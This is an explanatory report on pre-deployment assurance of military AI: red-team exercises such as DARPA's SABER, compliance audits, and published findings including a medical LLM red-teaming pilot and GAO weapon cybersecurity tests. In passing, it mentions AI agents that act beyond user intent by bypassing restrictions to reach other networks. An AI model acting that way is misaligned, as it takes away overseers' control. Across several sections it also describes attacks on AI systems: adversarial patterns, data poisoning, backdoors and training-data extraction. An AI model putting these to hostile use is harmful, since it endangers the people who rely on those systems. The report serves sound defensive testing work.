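# Red-Team Testing and Compliance Audits of Military AI Systems Before Deployment

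## What does it mean to assure a military AI system before deployment?

Assuring a military AI system means using evidence to give the official who must approve it justified confidence that it will do what its makers claim in its intended use. The evidence can come from laboratory tests, field trials, simulations and the developer's records. It can also come from red-team exercises, in which a team deliberately tries to make the system fail, and compliance audits, in which a reviewer checks the system and its records against set rules. Armed forces relied on tests, mock attacks and audits long before they bought AI, but some of the assumptions behind those methods are weaker for software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules.

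### Basic terms

Suppose an army wants to buy software that finds tanks in video from a reconnaissance drone, and a general must decide whether brigades may rely on it. Assurance would give the general good reason to believe that the software will find most of the tanks in the region where the brigades expect to fight.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If a contract requires tank-detection software to find 90 percent of the tanks in an agreed set of images, engineers verify the software by showing that it does. Validation means checking that the system serves the real mission. The same software would fail validation if the agreed images showed tanks in open fields but the enemy parks under trees. Both checks also apply to training data. Under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*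 (2025), verified data are good enough to train a credible model, and validated data suit the mission and its surroundings.

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging the results against requirements. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes the main stages. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to get feedback on a design before production or deployment. For the tank finder, they might fly the drone over parked tanks and note the angles at which detection fails. Government testers run operational tests to judge whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. An ordinary drone crew would use the near-final software against a unit that hides its vehicles and jams the video link.

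A red team is a group with authority to act as an adversary, or as a careless user, to find ways a system fails. To test the tank finder, its members might try patterned panels on tank roofs until one kept the system from detecting the tanks. A compliance audit is a structured check in which someone who did not build the system compares it, its records and its makers' process with stated rules. An auditor of the tank finder would ask where the training images came from and whether the responsible official signed each test report.

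Fielding a system means putting it into operational use, as opposed to trials, exercises or experiments. The army fields the tank finder when crews take it on real patrols. A system is mission-critical if its failure would make the mission fail or cause serious unintended harm, which depends on the system's use as much as on its software. The tank finder is mission-critical when artillery fires on its detections, but probably not when clerks use it to sort old footage.

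### The American institutions

Much of the public material on this work is American, and several names in it have changed. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War. President Trump's September 2025 order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), authorises the second name but leaves statutory references to the Department of Defense in force until the law changes.

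The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies AI tools across the department and writes guidance on testing them. CDAO (2024) published separate test frameworks for the model, the people who work with it, its integration with other systems and its performance in operations. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that it marks no new technical milestone.

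The operational test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing across the department and by law approves the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. Staff cuts in 2025 reduced its capacity for oversight, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for developmental test policy. In August 2025 the department also placed the CDAO under this official, which CDAO (2025) presented as a way to speed up AI adoption.

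The National Security Agency (NSA), responsible for signals intelligence and cybersecurity, runs the Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. The centre promotes secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre's place in the agency may change. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the future of the centre's parent unit was unclear.

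### Four kinds of system

The right evidence depends on what the software does. For sensor and target recognition, as in the tank finder, the main evidence is error rates on images that resemble the intended theatre and that the developers kept out of training. One rate is not enough. Suppose the drone films 100 tanks, and the software marks 90 of them along with 30 lorries. Its recall, the share of tanks it found, is 90 percent, but its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is only 75 percent. That many false marks is acceptable if an analyst checks every mark, but not if a gunner fires on them.

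An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Testers need evidence about the whole weapon, including the means of stopping it, not just its accuracy in recognizing targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a review before formal development begins. Among other things, the reviewers must confirm that the weapon will either complete an engagement within the time the commander intends, or else break off or obtain further orders. They must also confirm that the design and the plan for its use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

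Decision-support systems analyse, rank or recommend, while a person formally decides. Palantir built the best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, which Vincent describes as serving command and control, battlefield awareness and the merging of intelligence. The evidence has to cover the person and the software together, because some people consistently trust automated systems too much or too little, which is known as automation bias. If staff officers hurriedly approve nearly every recommendation, the headquarters adopts the software's errors. Testing the software alone would not show whether this happens.

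General-purpose models are large AI models, usually commercial, that can do many tasks and were not built for one military use. The main example is large language models, which produce text in response to written requests. The CDAO history page describes GenAI.mil, a service that offers generative AI tools to all of the Department of Defense's military, civilian and contract employees. With so many users, there is no single task against which to measure a model. Testers may have to find out how well it does a given job and which other jobs it does unreliably. In early 2025 the department described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

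Some of these models now work as agents, which take actions on computers as well as write answers. NSA (2026), guidance issued with other agencies, sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as bypassing restrictions to reach other networks. It covers incidents during evaluation in particular. The evidence for an agent must therefore include what it does with its access, and the test site itself needs safeguards.

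The categories overlap. An autonomous weapon usually contains a target recogniser, and a decision-support system can contain a language model. The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy, which means that people have delegated a task to a machine, from AI, which is one way of carrying out the task. A weapon with no learned component can be autonomous, and it still raises the questions about control but not the problems specific to machine learning.

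### Why learned software is harder to assure

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote down. A tester can read the code of a missile-warning program, see that it sounds an alarm above a certain heat reading, and choose tests on either side of that value. Older forms of AI work the same way, and the Department of Defense treats them as "just software" for testing. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until most outputs are right. The resulting procedure consists of numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and a large language model billions. A single parameter generally has no plain meaning, so a reviewer cannot look up what the tank finder treats as a tank by reading its code.

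Testers therefore have to infer the system's behaviour from samples, which may not resemble wartime conditions. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies study of Air Force testing, gives the simple example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. The mismatch can also grow slowly, as dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape changes, and even an update to the sensor's software can cause it. Models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside the range of their training data, so they may give a wrong answer without warning.

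Engineers normally deal with unfamiliar conditions by defining an operating envelope, the range of conditions, tasks and targets for which a system has passed its tests and been approved. For an aircraft, this might be a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. Within the envelope, behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore sample a few well-spaced points and interpolate. If detection works from 500 and 1,000 metres, it should work from 750. The Department of Defense warns that this method tends to overestimate how predictable learned systems are. Their failures can be scattered through the envelope instead of lying at its edges, and usually no theory predicts where. Very small changes in input can also produce sharply different outputs, so testers may be unable to reproduce a failure they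 have just seen. Mathematical analysis can put a limit on a trained model's worst error, but only for some models.

An enemy can search for these failures. The National Academies committee cites a well-known demonstration in which researchers caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A failure rate measured in trials holds only under the conditions of those trials, and an enemy can change the conditions. Suppose the tank finder fails on one image in ten thousand during trials because of an unusual pattern of light and shade. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank, the failure rate for those tanks may approach 100 percent, even though the software is the same.

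An enemy with access to the training data can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. The committee judges it intractable to test for every possible trigger, so defence depends largely on protecting the data and monitoring the system while it runs. The committee also says that ordinary weaknesses in software, networks and supply chains frequently outweigh these new attacks. A red team that tested the drone only against painted tanks could miss an easier way in through its data link.

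### Three kinds of evidence

Since no single method copes with all of this, the official who approves a system has to combine evidence of different kinds, and each kind supports only certain claims. For the tank finder they might look like this:

| Evidence | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Measured testing | In terrain and weather like those of the trials, the software misses about one tank in ten. | It will miss one in ten when the enemy has studied it. |
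| Red-team exercise | A roof panel with this pattern can hide a tank from the software. | No other pattern can. |
| Compliance audit | The developer kept the test images apart from the training images and has records to show it. | The software finds tanks reliably. |

Measured testing estimates how often a system fails under sampled conditions. The estimate applies to the battlefield only to the extent that those conditions resemble it. Its precision depends on the number of trials, which matters most when failures are rare.

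Red teaming shows that particular failures are possible. The Department of Defense recommends it for finding the worst cases that lie between the points of a planned test. It suits this purpose because testers use the result of each attempt to choose the next, but this also means the results are not a random sample. If 40 of a red team's 50 attempts succeed, that does not mean the software will fail 80 percent of the time in service, because the team was concentrating on a weakness. If all 50 fail, another team with more time or better information might still succeed.

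An audit shows whether people took the required steps and recorded them. GAO's 2025 study of weapons testing audited policies rather than a single system. GAO compared the department's test policies with practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early, and examined documents from eight weapon programmes. It found that the policies were not fully consistent with those practices and made 13 recommendations, seven of which the department fully accepted. The findings do not measure how well any of the eight weapons performs.

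The three kinds of evidence are more useful together. Testers can measure the effect of a threat once a red team has uncovered it, which is why the National Academies committee wants testers and red teams to work closely with each other. After the red team finds its roof panel, testers can establish at what distances and in what light the panel works, and an auditor can check that the developer's repaired version went through the same trials. With a backdoor, the order may have to be reversed. No practical number of tests could rule out every trigger, so records of who supplied and handled the training data may be the best evidence to start from.

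## How is a red-team exercise on a military AI system carried out?

The organisers of a red-team exercise on a military AI system start from a decision that needs to be made about the system. They choose which enemy the team will play, how much the team may know and what it may attack. The team attacks the system and records the results, the developers fix what they can, and the team attacks again.

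The most detailed public plan for red-teaming military AI in the field is SABER, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in March 2025. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, its manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors that operational AI red-teaming, meaning attacks on complete systems in the settings where troops would use them, did not yet exist. The Defense Department's cybersecurity testers already followed an established sequence, looking for weaknesses together with a system's owners before attacking it as an enemy would, but according to Bastian the department had only isolated searches for vulnerabilities in AI.

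### Choosing the enemy and the rules

The decision determines what counts as a failure. If the general in the tank-finder example wants to know whether artillery may fire on the software's detections, the team should try above all to make it mark something harmless as a tank. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that the people responsible for a system state what it must not do as well as what they want it to do. The team then has definite outcomes to aim for and is less likely to spend time collecting odd but harmless errors.

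Next the organisers write a threat model, which describes the aims, knowledge and access of the attackers the team will represent. An infantry unit that wants to hide its tanks may know only that the drones overhead use some kind of recognition software. A foreign intelligence service may have stolen a copy of the model or placed someone inside a supplier. If a team playing the infantry unit cannot hide a tank, that result shows very little about what the intelligence service could do. Threat models also go out of date as attacks change. The National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s.

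The threat model guides how much access the team gets. White-box access lets the team see the model's parameters, while black-box access only lets it submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when the team knows the type of model but not its parameters. In hidden-box conditions, the team usually cannot submit trial inputs before it attacks.

Giving a red team more access to a system makes weaknesses easier to find, but it can also exaggerate the danger. DARPA's programme solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) points out that most earlier researchers assumed full access to the parameters and direct control over the model's inputs. Their results therefore give an upper limit on what attacks can achieve, and nobody knows how close an enemy could come to it in the field. SABER's organisers will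 not give the team database passwords, install backdoors on sensors for it or hand over parameters before an attack, but they plan to vary the level of access between trials. Testers can then see whether an attack works only with the parameters, in which case those need better protection, or works without any inside knowledge, in which case the system itself needs to change.

Under SABER's rules, an attack counts only if it acts through the AI. The team may break into a ground vehicle's computer and alter the model so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not seize the steering directly. This separates weaknesses in the AI from those that ordinary cybersecurity tests already look for, but the results will not show whether a real enemy would find it easier to bypass the AI.

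According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each SABER red-team event lasts at least seven days, and all attendees need a security clearance of secret or above. The red team may learn from one trial to the next but does not confer with the blue team, which provides and operates the target. The organisers will also examine how hard the attacks are to notice.

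### What the team attacks

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter a system, affect it or take data out of it. Bastian's diagram of a typical battlefield system marks eight such points, and several are far from the model.

The red team attacks the training data and supply chain to test whether the developer would notice tampering. An enemy may be able to corrupt the data without breaking into anything, by staging a scene that it expects drones to film and engineers to later use for training. DARPA gives the example of an attacker who gains access to stored training data and makes a model perform worse in one particular environment but not on test ranges, so ordinary trials on those ranges would miss the damage. Attackers can also exploit open-source software and public datasets. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team to look for planted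 weaknesses as early as developmental testing.

Poisoned data are hard to include in an exercise because the harm appears only after the developer retrains the model. DARPA will test the pipelines that carry such data but does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the data. The problem is worse for large language models, which learn from an enormous general collection of text before their developers adapt them to particular tasks. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-led red-teaming of AI companies, leaves open how a team could test for poisoning at that first stage. To test defences against backdoors, the National Academies committee suggests that testers plant a simulated backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the software that monitors the model detects the failure.

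When the team probes the model itself, it tests how easily altered inputs change the output and whether an attacker could extract information from the model. Even an attacker with limited access to the model may be able to reconstruct part of its training data by submitting many inputs. For the tank finder, this might reveal which enemy vehicles the army had photographed and, by omission, which it had not.

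Red teams attack sensors and alter the physical scene to test whether a weakness found on a computer persists outdoors. A pattern that fools a model in a digital image has to keep working as the drone moves, the light changes, and rain or glare interferes. The attack may also have to work against several sensors, because a painted panel that fools a camera may not affect lidar, which measures distance with laser light. SABER's ground vehicle will probably carry radar and lidar as well as optical and thermal cameras, and DARPA told bidders to consider effects on more than one of these sensors.

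The team tests whether an intruder who gets into one part of the surrounding software and network can reach the AI from there. Those parts include the data links, the servers that train new versions of the model, and the system that delivers those versions to drones in the field. The original model's accuracy does not matter if an intruder can use a stolen maintenance password to replace the model on every drone.

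Finally, the team can test the operator. DARPA will judge SABER's attacks partly by their effect on the decisions of a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question designers' assumptions about users, including how much users rely on a system and how it displays uncertainty to them. For the tank finder, the team could slip manipulated footage into an analyst's normal work and count the false marks that reach the gunners. The result would depend on the analyst's workload, so a trial with rested analysts and plenty of time would probably understate the problem.

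### Attempts, findings and repair

Teams can make many of their early attempts in simulation. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends software that automatically searches simulated scenarios for failures, such as those caused by a weak GPS signal, because this costs far less than discovering them in the field. The tools it proposes do not yet cover jamming, false signals or the deliberate blocking of sensors. A simulation includes only the physical effects its builders put into it, so an attack that succeeds there still needs a trial on the real system.

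In the field, the team needs a baseline. SABER's government team will first attack each system with existing tools, so that later trials can show how much the new ones add. A useful record of each attempt, including failures, gives the software version, the team's level of access, the conditions, the time and money spent, and the effect. If failures are left out, an official who reads that the team found two weaknesses cannot tell whether it made three attempts or three hundred. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard templates for reporting flaws, partly because the same flaw may affect other systems that use the same model.

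The team has to consider both how much harm an attack would do and how likely an enemy is to carry it out when rating the severity of a finding. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines risk in these terms. Suppose one attack on the tank finder hides a single tank from one angle and requires a stolen copy of the model, while another uses cheap paint to make buses look like tanks. The team should rate the paint attack higher if artillery fires on the detections. The difference is smaller if analysts use the software only to count vehicles, so the team has to rate each attack against the system's intended use.

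Developers can respond to a finding by retraining the model on examples of the attack, adding another sensor, closing off a database or asking the commander to use the system in a narrower range of conditions. Majumdar and colleagues stress that someone must then check that the fix works and has not caused new problems. They call red-teaming without this step "merely a performative exercise". A retest should therefore include more than the original attack. A tank finder retrained on pictures of one roof panel may have learned to recognise only that panel, and may have become worse at finding unpainted tanks. The red team needs to try other panels, and the testers need to repeat the ordinary accuracy trials.

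Under SABER, DARPA will share what it learns with the blue teams, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme.

### SABER's design and progress

SABER is meant to build a model AI red team that the department can copy. In 2025 Bastian said the department lacked rules for certifying such teams, a test ground where they could combine physical and digital attacks, procedures for conducting the attacks, and adequate tools. He hypothesized that a team equipped with the latest physical, cyber, electronic-warfare and AI-specific techniques would assess battlefield systems more effectively than one without them.

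In DARPA's *SABER* programme, several contractors develop the techniques, and one combines them into a toolkit. Blue teams supply existing systems, and a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The targets are autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to the programme page. These systems use AI to interpret data, for example to recognise an obstacle. Language models and other generative AI are out of scope.

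The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In one, a ground vehicle tries to cross rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the other, a drone attempts reconnaissance or strike missions, and the team tries to make it fail. Each exercise contains four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

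ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, as fractions of a maximum. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in that setting. A damaging, fast and cheap attack makes the weighted sum small and the score high. DARPA wants the score to exceed its month-one baseline by 10 percent in month three, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine.

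Suppose the vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 10 under attack, so that P is 0.5, and the attack uses 40 percent of the maximum time and 30 percent of the maximum cost. With equal weights, the sum is 0.4 and the score is 2.5. A better attack that cuts the speed to 5 kilometres an hour for the same time and cost raises the score to about 3.2. The score rises just as much if the vehicle still averages 10 kilometres an hour but the attack uses only 25 percent of the maximum time and 20 percent of the maximum cost. An official deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see all three components, because the score alone does not show how badly the vehicle performs.

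The cause of any improvement would also be somewhat uncertain, because the same government team attacks the same kind of system for both the baseline and the later scores. By month nine the team will have better tools but will also know the vehicle better, and the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates an award to the defence contractor BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. The contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part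 in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE award, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise ends in November 2027. The full results may never be public, because much of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

### Experts, crowds and automated tools

SABER relies on experts, who are expensive and hard to find in the right combination. *AI Integrity* notes that traditional cybersecurity teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may not know how a state's hackers operate. DARPA addresses this by assembling one team from several contractors. Such a team can combine a break-in, a jammed sensor and a painted object in a single attack, but it can make only a limited number of attempts in a week on a test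 range, and another team might choose different attacks. Srivastava and colleagues at the IT company Infosys list slowness, cost and inconsistency among the main drawbacks of manual red-teaming.

A crowdsourced exercise brings in many more people, most of them without specialist training. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 online pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 457 people enrolled. They tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a travel adviser get its facts wrong. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise on office software from four developers. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own team may know too much about the system, adopt the developer's idea of harm and have members who are too alike. This is plausible,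 but they do not measure how much more a crowd finds than an in-house team testing the same models.

Crowdsourced red-teaming suits a text service such as GenAI.mil better than a drone. When a bidder asked DARPA about using a crowd in SABER, the agency answered that the attacks take place on site, which makes it difficult to use a distributed team. The clearance rules further limit who can take part. A military could still recruit a crowd from its own cleared staff, who would at least resemble the system's real users.

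Automated red-teaming uses software to generate attacks and judge the results. Once it is set up, each further attempt takes little effort, so testers can repeat a large set of attacks after every change to a model. Most of these tools test whether chatbots produce harmful text. *RedPhys* (2026) extends the approach to models that interpret the physical world or plan actions in it. Its AI agent examines each scene, decides what error to aim for and guides the creation of test cases that might cause it. DARPA hopes to eventually have a similar tool that takes information about a system and recommends which attacks a team should try.

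Automation does not guarantee repeatable results. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden output, can change between sessions on the same application, so they suggest averaging over many runs. The rate also depends on whether the attempts suit the application. A banking chatbot tested with questions unrelated to banking may look safe or unsafe for irrelevant reasons.

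| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | High, especially in the field | Few attempts, but able to combine physical, network and AI attacks | Low unless the team records every step |
| Crowdsourced exercise | Low per participant, though organisers must recruit people and check what they find | Many kinds of user and misuse, but little access to secret or physical systems | Low, because a new crowd will try different things |
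| Automated tools | High to build, low per attempt | Many variations on attacks that the tool can generate, few outside them | High for a fixed set of attacks, although scores can vary between runs |

The methods can build on one another. If an expert finds a new way to mislead the tank finder, engineers can turn it into a thousand simulated variations and run them on every later version, which frees the expert to look for other weaknesses.

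### How wide should an exercise be?

According to Majumdar and colleagues, all three methods can be applied too narrowly. Red-teaming grew out of Prussian war games and Cold War simulations, and armies came to use it to question plans and assumptions. In AI, they argue, it has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models, especially generative ones. They propose that teams test the model (the micro level) and also examine the whole system and the organisation around it (the macro level) through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

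The macro level includes questions that attacking a model cannot answer. At inception, a red team would ask whether the task needs AI. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice a gradual loss of accuracy, or whether frequent false alarms have taught the staff to ignore warnings. Even if the brigades' tank finder is robust, its accuracy might drop unnoticed because nobody is assigned to check it after the seasons change. A red team brought in after the software is finished can report such problems, but the army will already have paid for the design.

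Bastian agrees with part of the argument. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model" and needed to cover the whole pipeline. SABER therefore covers sensors, data and software, but not whether a unit should have an autonomous vehicle at all or whether the contractor's managers reward engineers for reporting problems.

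In practice, a wider scope makes results harder to compare. An official can easily compare the results of two teams that attack two tank-detection systems with the same images and access, but not if one team spends its week on a supplier's security and the other on the habits of drone crews. SABER already has this problem on a small scale. DARPA will normalise time and cost separately for each exercise and may change the weights, so a score of 3 for the ground vehicle may not mean the same as a 3 for the drone. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their proposal. It requires coordination across an organisation, the necessary tools do not yet exist, and methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI.

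How much the objection matters depends on the decision. For an official approving a single system, an unexamined attack route is a greater danger than a score that is hard to compare. An army choosing between two tank-detection systems needs a common measure. It could test both against the same fixed set of attacks, then let the team freely investigate each system's data links, suppliers and crews. The team would report those findings in words instead of adding them to the score.

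## What have red-team exercises found, and what do the findings prove?

Published accounts of red-team exercises on American military systems describe hundreds of questionable answers from language models, a person detector that Marines evaded with a cardboard box, and a weapon system that two testers took over within a day. Most of these accounts leave out how many attempts the teams made or what they counted as a success. They are therefore much better evidence that a system can fail than of how often it will.

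### Language models in military medicine

In autumn 2024 the CDAO tested three popular language models for weaknesses in summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, two possible uses in military medicine. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to the Pentagon announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise as a pilot for the CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme.

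Volunteers simulated real tasks, such as summarising a patient's record, using fictional cases to protect privacy. The organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias, a Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). The spokesperson declined to name the models afterwards, so outside readers cannot tell whether the results apply to a product that a particular hospital uses.

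The department did not define "finding" in its announcement or in its answers to DefenseScoop. The word "potential" suggests that at least some of the 800 were unconfirmed. The spokesperson described only one kind of problem, demographic bias, and gave no example. A summary that omits a drug allergy is far more dangerous than one that gets a patient's job wrong, but each could count as one finding.

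*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), which reports on a civilian workshop held in August 2024, defines a vulnerability more precisely, as a realistic clinical prompt that leads a model to give a response that could cause clinical harm. A participant therefore has to show that a clinician might plausibly type the prompt and that the answer could hurt someone. The workshop mixed clinicians with computer specialists because developers without medical training may not recognise a dangerous answer. The Pentagon's choice of participants had the same advantage.

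Even with a good definition, 800 findings would not give a failure rate without the number of attempts. The total works out at about four findings per participant. If no conversation with the models produced more than one finding, about 40 percent of conversations produced one if each participant held ten, and about 4 percent if each held a hundred. The announcement also does not break down the findings by model or by job, so a hospital could not use it to choose among the three models or to decide that note-taking is safer than giving advice.

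The department intended to turn the results into benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test cases for evaluating later products, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. For example, if a participant found that a model left out allergies when a patient's notes were long, testers could write 500 long records containing allergies, give them to every model on offer and count the omissions. This would produce a rate for that failure, but not for failures that the participants never thought of. In the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), the Pentagon's acting health chief said that the findings would also shape policy on responsible use.

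### What a bounty pays for

Earlier in 2024 the CDAO had offered money for examples of bias in an open-source chatbot. The exercise ran from 29 January to 27 February with a prize fund of $24,000, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, oversaw it and scored the entries. They used a legal definition of bias, which required the model's output to disproportionately affect a federally protected group. That definition gave participants a clearer target than "potential vulnerabilities", but it still left a lot to the judges' discretion.

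The winner described the judging in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a blog post under his online name, securingdev. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a second round, in which most of the money went to the top three. Participants had to invent plausible military uses, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training. The judges rejected some of his early findings because the model had hedged its stereotypes with words such as "might" or "likely". They accepted several others, but reclassified them as "not applicable" after he asked for their priority to be corrected. The organisers also changed some rules between the rounds.

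This account comes from one competitor who had a grievance, although he won, and he accepts that the organisers were trying something new without an established way to score it. It still shows that the number of findings can be a poor measure of how biased a model is. He submitted 150 findings himself, and if he hadn't spent the month competing, the total would have been lower but the chatbot would have been just as biased.

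Some of his evidence was stronger than a single bad answer. In one test the model chose the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the odds of a random chooser repeating its first choice nine more times are about one in a billion. This rules out chance but doesn't prove bias, since the three might have been the best qualified or the first on the list. To show bias, a tester has to change only the protected characteristic, for example by exchanging the names of a man and a woman, and see whether the choice changes. securingdev writes that he eventually adopted roughly this method, holding most factors constant and varying one.

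### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known case of people defeating a military AI system by physical means comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads better awareness of their surroundings. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds*, which Hauptman quotes in the Task & Purpose article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Marines spent six days walking in front of a detector so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot that carried it. The detector did not pick up any of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree that he had stripped and held in front of him.

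The source for the result is Phil Root, the army officer who managed Squad X. He was in a position to know and had little reason to invent a failure in his own programme. DARPA (2019) confirms that he ran the programme and that it worked with Marines at a base in California, which fits the setting of his account. But the public knows of the result through his recollection alone, and its retelling in a book and then in the press adds no independent evidence. The retellings also lack details that a test report would contain: how far away the detector normally noticed a walking person, how often it raised false alarms, and whether anyone had adjusted its sensitivity.

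If the story is accurate, it proves that people without computer skills or special equipment could defeat that version of the detector. This is important because an enemy could copy the method in an afternoon. It also illustrates the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since the training data showed people walking and the Marines stopped looking like that. However, eight successes out of eight do not mean that every enemy soldier would get through. The Marines had a day to experiment, apparently knew about the detector's training, and were not under fire. Enemy soldiers might not realise that a detector was there, or might be unwilling to somersault across 300 metres of open ground.

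### Weapons that their managers thought secure

A larger body of results comes from ordinary cybersecurity tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on test reports on weapon systems from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials in nine programme offices, which manage the development of individual weapons. Testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years. The review does not address AI specifically, but the tank finder would depend on the same sort of passwords, networks and maintenance.

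The testers mostly used simple methods. A team of two gained access to one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several others could look up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A test official cautioned GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, since an enemy with months to work would not care whether a password took hours or days to break.

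Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a third team rebooted a system to simulate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. In another case the software detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

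Many programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been assessed for cybersecurity. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, but GAO found that installed controls did not always work. One system limited what each user could do but sent passwords internally without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and use it. Officials told the auditors that penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, are a better indicator of security than compliance documents.

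Other officials dismissed their test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy has more time and money, and that the extra access helps a team with a few days to imitate one with years. Extra access can exaggerate the danger, but the vulnerability still exists. An official who wants to reject the result should have to say which information the enemy lacks and why it will remain secret.

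GAO's evidence has limits. To keep the report unclassified, the auditors withheld the systems' names and the details of their weaknesses, and they warned that no example applies to every weapon. Developers may have fixed some of the flaws before fielding, but the tests probably missed many others. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. The teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system used it.

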